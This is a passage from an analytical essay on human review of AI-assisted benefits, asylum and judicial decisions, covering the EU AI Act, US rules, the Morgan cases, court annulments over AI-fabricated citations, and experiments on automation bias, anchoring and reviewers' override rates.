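Each item gives the reviewer an ability, but none requires her to use it on a particular file. A system can be perfectly designed even if an official who could have overridden the score never opened the transcript. The Act requires more for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. No similar rule applies to a benefits refusal or a draft judgment.

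Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Under Article 27, certain deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and describe in the assessment how they will carry out human oversight. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a provider can include an override button, but the deployer decides how much time the reviewer has and what happens to her when she disagrees.

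These high-risk duties do not yet apply to the uses in Annex III, because amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. DLA Piper's account from earlier in July 2026 describes the oversight duties in Articles 14, 26 and 27 and mentions no change to their content.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A tool that only summarises may fall outside the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) exempts a system in an Annex III area if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify, for example, if it performs a preparatory task for an assessment. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions but are not binding by themselves, give file-handling software as an example and mention text processing. The provider makes the initial judgement about whether its system qualifies.

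An asylum office in the EU might use a summary tool like the Home Office's. The provider could argue that the tool only prepares the file and that a caseworker assesses the claim. A claimant could reply that a summary materially influences the outcome if it leaves out the second of her two arrests. The claimant's argument is stronger if caseworkers rely on the summary instead of the transcript, and the provider's is stronger if they read everything anyway. Whether the exemption applies therefore depends partly on how the deployer's staff use the summary, which the provider may not know when it classifies the product.

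A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating aspects of a person from their personal data, so a tool that scored Castell's need for care would remain high-risk. It is less clear whether a plain summary evaluates her. If the provider sold summarising and scoring as separate products, the summary tool might fall outside the high-risk rules even though its omissions affected the score.

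Recital 61 states that AI may support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". As a recital, it guides how the Act is interpreted but does not itself ban machine judgments. Recital 61 also excludes purely administrative work, such as anonymising judgments, from the high-risk category. Some national law is stricter. The Dutch authority notes that France prohibits algorithmic decisions in the legal domain.

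### American rules on who reviews

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with legal, material or similarly significant effects. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight and train the people who operate these systems. They must also give affected people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

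Some states have more specific rules for health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

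These state laws specify which profession the decision-maker must belong to, and California's also specifies what the professional must consider. They are easier to enforce than a general requirement for oversight because an inspector can check who held the licence and whether the patient's history was in the file. They still cannot guarantee that the doctor thought about that history. They also protect patients mainly against wrongful refusals, since an insurer can let software approve claims without a doctor.

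All these rules depend on a threshold for how much a machine's output may influence a decision. The test in *SCHUFA* is whether the decider draws strongly on the output. In M-25-21 it is whether the output is a principal basis for the decision, and in the AI Act's exemption it is whether the output materially influences the outcome. The wording of *SCHUFA* and the memorandum suits scores and recommendations, which an official either follows or rejects. A summary gives the official nothing to follow or reject, so officials can depend on one without feeling that they are relying on it for the decision.

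### The one who decides must hear

The law on who may decide is much older than these rules. In the leading American case, a statute allowed the Secretary of Agriculture to set maximum rates for selling agents at the Kansas City stockyards, but only after a "full hearing". An examiner took the evidence, and an acting secretary heard the oral argument. The Secretary then signed an order stating that he had carefully considered the whole record. The agents claimed that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff.

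A lower court struck out that claim, but the US Supreme Court reinstated it in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Court held that the order's own statement about careful consideration could not be conclusive, because otherwise an official could satisfy the statute "by mere assertion". The agents were entitled to prove what had happened. Later courts most often quote this sentence from the judgment, "The one who decides must hear."

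The Secretary could "hear" a case without sitting through the testimony. Subordinates could take, sift and analyse the evidence, so long as he considered and weighed it himself. The US Supreme Court ruled out an order based on evidence and arguments that only an assistant had considered. If the law allowed the Secretary to hand the case to an assistant, the assistant would have to make the order too. On this reasoning, an AI system that sorts documents or summarises evidence resembles the staff whose help was allowed, while one that settles the outcome for an official to sign resembles the assistant who considered the case but did not make the order.

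The case later returned to the US Supreme Court, which declared the order void in *Morgan v. United States* (1938) because the agents had still not had a full hearing. Officials on the government's side had prepared the findings, and the agents had no chance to answer them before the Secretary adopted them. The Court held that quasi-judicial proceedings must meet basic requirements of fair play. A claimant who never sees the AI-written summary of her own interview could make a similar complaint.

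After the Secretary fixed the rates again, the agents' lawyers questioned him in court about how he had reached his decision, including how and to what extent he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his subordinates. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court held that the lower court should never have allowed these questions. It reasoned that a judge could not be questioned this way, and that courts and agencies had to respect each other's independence.

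In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that, at least where an official has made formal findings, a party may question the official about how the decision was made only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Without this limit, every losing party could use an appeal to question whether the official had paid attention, and officials would spend their time defending old decisions. But the limit also means that a party who claims that an official never considered her case may be unable to question the one person who knows.

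Modern case-management software records who opened which document and for how long, evidence that did not exist in 1941. A claimant could argue that a log is an ordinary business record and contains nothing about anyone's thoughts. The agency could reply that the log shows how far the official studied the case record, and that the Court barred inquiry into that subject. The 1941 ruling concerned litigants questioning a Secretary, so it does not by itself prevent an inspector or the agency from examining the logs.

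### When the reasons give the machine away

Courts cannot observe a decider's thinking, so they have to look for evidence of it in the decision itself. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award in a dispute between an association of residential care providers and the public health agency Santé Québec. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

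The arbitrator had upheld a contractual time limit for claims. According to translated excerpts published by Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, the judge looked up the court decisions cited in support of the award and found that they did not exist. Their reference numbers led to unrelated cases, and no one could find the cited article. Santé Québec argued that the court needed expert evidence before it could conclude that the arbitrator had used AI, but the judge applied the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities. Since every source the arbitrator relied on was false, the judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

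Invented citations are strong evidence that nobody checked the text, but weaker evidence that AI decided the case. The arbitrator might have decided first and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. The judge partly addressed this objection by finding that the failure to check had probably affected the outcome. The false authorities were central to the reasoning, so a more thorough check might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. The judge added that minimal use of AI, or a false reference on a minor issue, might not justify annulment.

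India's Supreme Court took a stricter approach in July 2026. It said that a ruling that relies on invented precedents is no decision in law, whether or not they affected the result. The High Court of South Africa quotes the passage in *FJL v TGO* (2026). This rule is easier to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their citations, but it also makes the parties start again when the invented precedents made no difference.

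*FJL v TGO* concerned two children whose father wanted to move them from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge had ordered that they stay while the father pursued an appeal. Shortly before the next hearing, the father's lawyers listed errors in that ruling, including a citation to a judgment that did not exist and quotations pieced together from other cases. The opposing lawyers accepted the list, and a senior law librarian confirmed it.

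Two of the three judges upheld the order and declined to discuss AI. In a separate opinion, Judge Ingrid Opperman called AI the most plausible explanation for the non-existent case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She would have found a breach of the constitutional right to a court hearing if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine". Because the outcome did not depend on that remark, it does not bind later courts. She then reconsidered the schooling order under genuine law and reached the same result as her colleagues. She also thought the errors called for a professional misconduct inquiry, in which the acting judge could explain them.

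The challenge to an award in favour of Valve, the company behind the games platform Steam, did not get as far. John LaPaglia, a customer, had claimed about 3,267 dollars in damages for allegedly inflated prices, in an arbitration joined with those of 22 other people. He lost in January 2025. According to the Israeli business newspaper Globes, the arbitrator had told the lawyers he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos Islands. LaPaglia alleged that the award contained facts nobody had raised, and that ChatGPT had classified parts of it as AI-written. A chatbot's output is poor evidence of who wrote a text, but any arbitrator who used facts from outside the record should explain them.

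In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the case on 9 December without considering whether the arbitrator had handed his job to AI. The court had no jurisdiction because Lapaglia's petition raised no question of federal law and he had not shown that more than 75,000 dollars was at stake. Valve had told the court that a state court in Washington had confirmed the award.

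South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal had earlier dealt with this problem in a case involving a human assistant. The assistant wrote the first draft of an arbitrator's award, and the losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. The court rejected the complaint because the parties had agreed to such help, and it asked whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". The assistant, now a lawyer, describes the case in ITWeb.

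That test works for AI too, but the order of events may differ. In the South African case, the assistant drafted the award after the arbitrator had explained his views and how he wanted them expressed. An AI system like the American construction arbitrator proposes the result before the human has formed a view. The parties' consent makes this easier to defend, as it did in the South African case.

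### Proof and presumption

Data protection law requires the organisation to show that a person was meaningfully involved, whereas the law on who may decide usually requires the affected person to show that the official was not. *The right to a human judge*, by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, explains why this is so difficult when the official is a judge. South African courts presume that judges keep their oath unless there is cogent evidence against it, and the drafting process, where that evidence would most likely be, is confidential.

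Every successful challenge so far has depended on a visible mistake. The father's lawyers in *FJL v TGO* found the false citations because anyone can look up a case, but nobody outside the office can check what a summary left out. As AI systems get better at citing real cases, visible mistakes like these will become rarer, whether or not judges and officials review the drafts more carefully.

Requiring judges to disclose their use of AI could make human oversight easier to check. Guidance for judges in England and Wales does not generally require them to describe their preparatory work, including any use of AI, and New Zealand's guidance says they need not disclose it. By contrast, guidelines from a Council of Europe body in December 2025 say that parties have a right to know which parts of a judicial decision AI assisted. According to press reports that Webber Wentzel cites, a draft South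 African policy would require judges to name the tool and describe any material contribution it made. A court could then test the judge's statement instead of guessing. A judge could still conceal the use of AI, but doing so would then be a breach in itself.

Data protection law also has limits. An organisation can prove that its reviewer had the transcript, the training and the time, but not what she thought while reading. The law does not generally solve the problem of secrecy in judging either, because data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity.

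### One signed refusal under both tests

Suppose a British benefits office uses one system to summarise Castell's interview, score her need for care and draft a letter ending her allowance. The letter includes the sentence "I have considered all the evidence in your case." An official reads the summary and the letter and signs after four minutes, without opening the transcript, in which Castell explains that she needs help five days a week.

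The decision has a legal effect, so the British rules apply if it was solely automated. The official reviewed the letter before it went out, and she had the training and authority to reject it. The office would argue that she also considered the relevant data, because the summary contained it. That argument is weak because the system worked from the interview and she saw only its summary. The ICO would probably find no meaningful human involvement, especially if the office had no record of what she did beyond her signature.

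Because the decision uses health information, the office would then need Castell's explicit consent or another permitted ground. It would also have to offer her human intervention and a chance to contest the result. If the office were in the EU, the scoring would also make the system high-risk from December 2027. The office could satisfy Article 26(2) by choosing a competent official and supporting her properly. The official's failure to open one transcript would not by itself prove a breach.

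Suppose Castell takes the same letter to a court that follows the *Morgan* cases and argues that the official never considered her case. The letter's sentence about considering all the evidence does not defeat her claim. But she cannot normally question the official, she does not know about the four minutes, and the letter contains no invented source, so the court would probably presume that the official had done her job. Castell would do better to argue that the decision is wrong, because the transcript contradicts it.

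Small changes in the facts alter these answers:

| What happened | Was there meaningful human involvement? | Did the official decide? |
|---|---|---|
| She read only the summary and signed | Probably not | Presumed, unless Castell finds evidence against it |
| The same, but the letter cites a medical report that does not exist | Probably not | In doubt, because the false source suggests that nobody checked |
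| She read the transcript, reached a conclusion and then had the system draft the letter, and the office has a record of this | Yes | Yes |
| She did the same, but the office kept no record | Yes, but the office may be unable to prove it | Presumed |

The official who read only the summary and the one who read the transcript but left no record produce identical letters. A court that presumes officials acted properly would accept both decisions, while a data protection authority that insists on proof might reject both, even though the second official did everything the law required except keep a record.

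## How reviewers behave when an AI has gone first

The presumption that an official who signed a decision also considered it is partly a claim about behaviour, so researchers can test it. Experiments with radiologists, law students, bank staff and social workers have had mixed results. Some reviewers gave up a correct judgement because a machine disagreed, while others ignored advice that would have helped them.

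Reviewers show automation bias when they accept a machine's errors or miss what its output leaves out. Anchoring is a subtler effect, in which a reviewer who rejects the machine's figure may still settle on one closer to it than she would have chosen alone.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI, some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Part of each gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions, but even the very experienced radiologists followed many wrong ones.

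Reviewers did better in a recent experiment on default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that the researchers built with the Superior Court of Los Angeles to check debt cases, whose files average 55 pages. The tool shows whether the creditor has met each legal requirement and quotes the passages that support the answer. The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the tool, for up to ten minutes per case.

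Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26 per cent faster than students without it. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students judged correctly. These losses were smaller than the gains.

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On technical defects that a creditor could fix by amending its papers, unassisted students objected to 31 per cent of sound cases and assisted students to 18 per cent. The tool also helped students notice when a creditor asked for more than it had originally claimed, which they caught in 17 of 18 reviews with the tool and 11 of 18 without it. For defects that should have ended the case, the figures were 9 of 11 and 8 of 11, too small a difference to mean much. The study's website marked unfinished requirements as satisfied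 when time ran out, so a slow student could appear to have missed a defect she never reached, which would make the unassisted group look worse.

The students added little to what the tool achieved alone. Assisted students were one to three percentage points more accurate than the tool on six of the seven requirements and two points less accurate on the other, and their overall advantage was not statistically significant. A court that adopted the tool would gain accuracy mainly from the software, although a student who corrected a wrong recommendation still made a difference to that defendant.

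Courts have also issued rulings containing AI errors that nobody had caught. R Street, an American think tank, describes how federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotations and misstated case outcomes. R Street attributes these failures to automation bias, but both judges later told a US senator that their chambers had released drafts before the usual checks. If so, the usual review never took place, and better training in how to read AI text would not have fixed the problem.

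### Missing what the output left out

A reviewer can check a false statement against its source, but to catch an omission she has to know or work out what should have been there. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), some American public defenders said that misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One described research tools that cited real cases for principles the cases did not support, an error that looking up the case number would not expose.

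A study of AI coding agents suggests how people miss errors in an AI's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Many had checked the code, but with generic tests that could not reveal the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

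The summary that left out Irene Castell's number of good days has the same kind of fault. An official would notice it only if she asked how many good days there are, and nothing in the summary prompts her to ask. The comparison with programming is limited, because a programmer can run the code again with different inputs, while an official has to reread the interview.

Giving reviewers a clearer account of the machine's work may not make their checks more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people who checked what AI agents had done. Participants missed small errors with large consequences when they used a display that listed the agent's steps. When a new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not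 meaningfully more accurate. Caseworkers who report that a tool helps them understand a file, as most did in the Home Office pilot, may be working faster but still missing more than they realise.

The form of AI help also matters. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints with either AI highlighting or an AI summary. Highlighting cut the time taken by 30 per cent without a measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A reader of a highlighted document can still see the rest of the text. The experiment didn't test whether students noticed facts deliberately left out of a summary, so it doesn't show how dangerous such omissions are.

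### Anchoring on the first figure

Judges were prone to anchoring before they had AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several studies of it. In the best known, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked German legal professionals to sentence a fictional shoplifter after throwing dice that the researchers had loaded. Those who threw a 3 gave about five months on average, and those who threw a 9 gave about eight, though they knew the number was irrelevant to the case. Because an AI system's figure is relevant, a reviewer has good reason to give it some weight, which makes it harder to tell when she has given it too much.

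Researchers can measure the pull if they record what a reviewer thinks before and after she sees the output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a way of doing so for pathologists who estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. It divides the distance the reviewer moved by that distance plus the gap that remains between her final answer and the AI's:

|final − own| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

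A result of 0 means the reviewer kept her first answer, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. In Castell's case, an official might conclude from the transcript that Castell needs help on five days a week, then see the AI's figure of two and settle on three. The official has moved two of the three days towards the AI's figure, so the result is two thirds. She has rejected the AI's answer, but Castell still loses her allowance because the rule requires at least four days.

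The same study separately counts cases of automation bias, in which a reviewer who was right on her own became wrong after seeing the AI's wrong answer. It divides these by all AI-assisted assessments, which can make a serious problem look small. If an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 files and reviewers give up a correct view in 20 of those 50, the rate is 2 per cent of all files but 40 per cent of the files the AI got wrong.

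Both measures require the reviewer to form her own view before seeing the AI's. An official who starts from an AI draft has no earlier view to return to, so laboratory figures may understate how much the draft influences her.

### Overriding in line with one's own preferences

Reviewers who resist the AI don't necessarily correct it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they returned. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if they chose well.

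A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals followed the two systems equally often, so the warning made no detectable difference. They followed neither system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most of them would have earned more money by following the AI every time.

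The grades still affected who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and against Italian applicants. A discriminatory system can therefore shift outcomes across many decisions even if reviewers disregard most of its advice.

The Joint Research Centre's own summaries stress different parts of this result. The centre's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasises that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both statements fit the data. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the AI in part to suit their own preferences, but those preferences had no more influence with an AI than without one.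 The experiment therefore shows that reviewers brought their own biases to the task, and it gives no sign that the AI made those biases worse.

Many participants may also not have been trying very hard. They were online panel members paid a few euros to choose between strangers, and careless clicking would also produce a figure near 55 per cent. Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals help a little here. They said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They also complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well.

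Officials may respond to AI advice differently from bankers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked 1,345 Dutch civil servants to judge cases with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found no sign that they deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. The experiment came soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm to pursue innocent families over childcare benefits. The scandal may have made the civil servants unusually wary of algorithms.

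### Volume and rare errors

The Los Angeles court reviews requests for default judgment in debt cases under time pressure and without AI. It handles as many as 30,000 requests a year, and its attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on each. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10 per cent needed a lower judgment amount, and 32 per cent had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to stop the case.

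Unassisted law students rejected most cases with such defects, but they had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist that the court did not use. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of tiredness, lack of time and poor instructions. It shows that decisions may already have had little checking before an AI system was introduced, and that is the fair baseline for judging what the system adds.

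A reviewer can also miss errors because she rarely sees them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target object missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. A second reviewer may not help much, because two people who see the same mostly correct files can both become prone to missing the same errors.

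As an AI system improves, then, the person checking it may catch a smaller share of its errors, but fewer people may suffer from wrong decisions. If a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 files and reviewers miss a fifth of them, 20 wrong decisions go out. If a better system makes ten errors and reviewers miss half, only five go out. But the reviewers now catch five errors instead of 80, for the same salaries.

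Reviewers become more careful after they see a machine fail, at least for a while. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The groups are small, and nobody has repeated the test with legal work.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 380 law students in India. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated how often they verified citations at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. This is weak evidence that bad experiences make people careful, because students who check more citations will also find more fabricated ones.

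### What happened with risk scores

Courts and welfare offices used numerical scores for years before they had language models. Studies of those scoring tools are dated, and the tools wrote no text, but the studies cover thousands of real decisions by officials.

Several studies concern bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendation had information that the algorithm lacked. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have misbehaved if released, so the researchers compared judges who received similar mixes of cases but released different shares of defendants. They estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these did no better than chance.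 The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked and reacted less to striking details.

Reviewers can also override recommendations more often for some groups than for others. Kentucky made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), she found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient in borderline cases, beyond the effect of the information in the score. She suggests that the recommendation shielded judges from blame if a released defendant later committed a crime.

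The EDPS describes the opposite fear, of overriding a system and then learning that it was right. With either fear, an official may follow the recommendation because that is safer for her, and teaching her about automation bias won't change that.

Judges sometimes override a risk score because they care about something it doesn't measure. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores, but reoffending did not clearly fall, and judges used the scores less over time. One reason was that they were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk because of their age. An accuracy test would count these lenient decisions as errors, but a judge who thinks young people are less blameworthy is applying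 a sentencing principle that the tool leaves out.

Elsewhere, officials rarely overrode the algorithm's result. In Catalonia, prison staff departed from RisCanvi, a tool that estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, in 3.2 per cent of cases, according to a 2021 report in the newspaper La Vanguardia. Spanish police use VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept its result 95 per cent of the time. Officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Staff changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to the digital rights group Panoptykon.

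These rates are much lower than the rates of disagreement in the hiring experiment or the bail studies. A low rate could mean that the tool was good, but it is hard to believe that a Polish job centre's questionnaire was right about more than 99 people in every 100. Knowing that a reviewer has the authority to change a result is very little help in predicting how often she will do so.

### When reviewers improved the result

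The best field evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in which social workers in an American county decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly selected group of the 4,681 families in the sample, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available. About 170 workers took part, whereas the randomised bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, followed a single judge.

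Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21 per cent among children whose cases came with the score. Workers did not simply pursue high scores. They investigated no more families overall, and investigations of high-scoring children did not increase. The researchers attribute the fall to the tool, which they say spared teams from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation and on what had changed at home. They also estimate that the algorithm would have done worse alone, but that estimate relies on modelling because the county could not legally let the algorithm decide.

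Several features of this setting would be hard to find in a benefits office. The workers discussed each case in teams of about five. They knew what the score was based on, and they had the caller's allegation, which the algorithm did not use. A reviewer who has information the algorithm lacks can add to its score, and she can look more closely where her information and the score disagree.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a second large experiment, with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. One group received a custom AI assistant and training in its use, a second received the assistant with only general training, and a third received no assistant. Districts with a median share of judges in the first group resolved about 6.3 per cent more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, and measures of writing quality did not worsen.

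That is good evidence about speed but weaker evidence about correctness, because litigants who can't see that a judge relied on a faulty answer may have no reason to appeal, and part of the writing assessment came from another language model. The training seems to have mattered, since it raised use of the assistant fourfold compared with general training and moved judges from open-ended legal questions whose answers are hard to verify towards improving text and summarising. These judges chose when to ask for help, so the AI had not usually gone first, unlike when a judge receives a finished draft to sign.

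### From scores to fluent drafts

The pressures that led officials to follow scores should still apply when the AI's output is text. A Polish clerk with a queue of applicants and a caseworker with a backlog of asylum claims both save time by agreeing with the AI, and both may fear having to explain a disagreement. Reviewers' own preferences will also persist. *Man and machine* cites studies that found extreme differences between judges in asylum cases, even though courts had assigned the cases at random.

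The benefits of review may carry over less well to AI summaries. Social workers in the child protection trial could compare the score with an allegation they had read for themselves. A caseworker who reads only an AI summary has nothing to compare it with, and her idea of what matters in the claim comes from the text she is supposed to check. The Los Angeles tool linked each answer to a quotation in the original file, so reviewers could check the answer against the source. The Home Office's summaries had no page references in the pilot, so its caseworkers were in a worse position to catch mistakes than the law students who caught most of the Los Angeles tool's.

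A draft also gives reasons, which a score does not. An official who disagrees with a score of 3 out of 10 can write her own explanation, but if she disagrees with a persuasive letter, she first has to find its flaw. This probably makes wrong answers harder to reject, though the evidence is thin. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals still mostly followed their own judgment when they were shown grades for each applicant's characteristics.

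Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, notes that existing research barely describes how often AI tools fail at legal work, how badly they fail, or how easily people can detect the failures. No published experiment appears to have given asylum caseworkers or benefits officials summaries that left out a decisive fact, or to have followed judges for months as they edited machine-written judgments. The Los Angeles students worked for one afternoon or evening on yes-or-no requirements whose answers were in the file. Whether Castell's sister gives "help" by standing by in case of a fall is a different kind of question, and the experiment can't show how well a reviewer would handle a confidently worded draft that answered it wrongly.

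## What a review step needs in order to work

A reviewer can have the authority to change a result and almost never use it, as the Polish job centres showed. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person's oversight is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can change what the system does or what follows from it.
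- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the case and the system to recognise a problem and to know what would fix it.
- **Self-control.** She can choose a course of action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risks that the review exists to reduce.

The official with Irene Castell's file needs the power to change the result, access to the original file, competence, enough time, and freedom from targets that reward agreement. Gaube and colleagues cover similar requirements with more practical questions. They ask whether overseers have the right information, notice what matters in it, interpret it correctly, are able to act, and have any useful action open to them.

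Both frameworks are based on argument and earlier research into automation, not on a trial showing that offices made fewer mistakes after meeting the conditions. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how fully each condition must be met.

### Power to change the result

The official has this power if she can decide to continue Castell's allowance and the money then arrives. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. An office creates one if it lets the official correct the summary but never recalculates the score, or if it still sends the letter at six o'clock after she ticks "disagree".

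Managers can also prevent staff from overriding a system even when the software allows it. The Polish staff were formally free to change a jobseeker's profile, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The staff also had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to override the system. A written rule that the official's finding takes effect without a manager's permission would remove the first of these obstacles.

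People without real power may also see themselves as bystanders. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system involving a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those with one. This fits Sterz and colleagues' argument that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An office that withholds any of these from an official can't fairly blame her for an error in a decision she signed.

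### The original file

The official needs the interview transcript, the doctor's note and the sister's statement, whether or not the system received them. The Dutch data protection authority's final guidance of July 2025 also requires reviewers to consider information beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

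Being allowed to open the transcript is of little use to an official if the transcript is in a separate system and takes two minutes to find. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring suffers when information is hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. The office could show the transcript beside the summary and link each statement to the passage that supports it. These links help the official check what the summary includes, but to notice what it leaves out, she needs a form with questions based on the rule. If the form asks how many days a week Castell needs help and on which page of the transcript Castell says so, the official can't complete it from a summary that omits the number.

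An explanation of the AI's result is a poor substitute for the file. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the system recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. Other research the EDPS cites suggests that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias. But even a good explanation of Castell's score would not reveal a fact that the system dropped before calculating the score.

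### Competence in the law and in the tool's errors

An official who knows the law can judge whether Castell's sister gives "help" by standing by in case of a fall, and if she also knows the tool, she can suspect that a summary has left out how often something happens. An experienced benefits lawyer may not know the tool, and a software specialist may not know the law. Sterz and colleagues don't list competence as a separate condition, because they think it makes the other conditions more likely to be met.

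The EDPS recommends that training include real examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. An office can follow this advice only if it collects the errors that its reviewers, claimants and appeal bodies find. Training on AI in general is less useful. In the Basque Country, courts received scores from a tool that assesses the risk of severe violence by a partner, but the EDPS reports that judges and police often lacked the training to interpret them.

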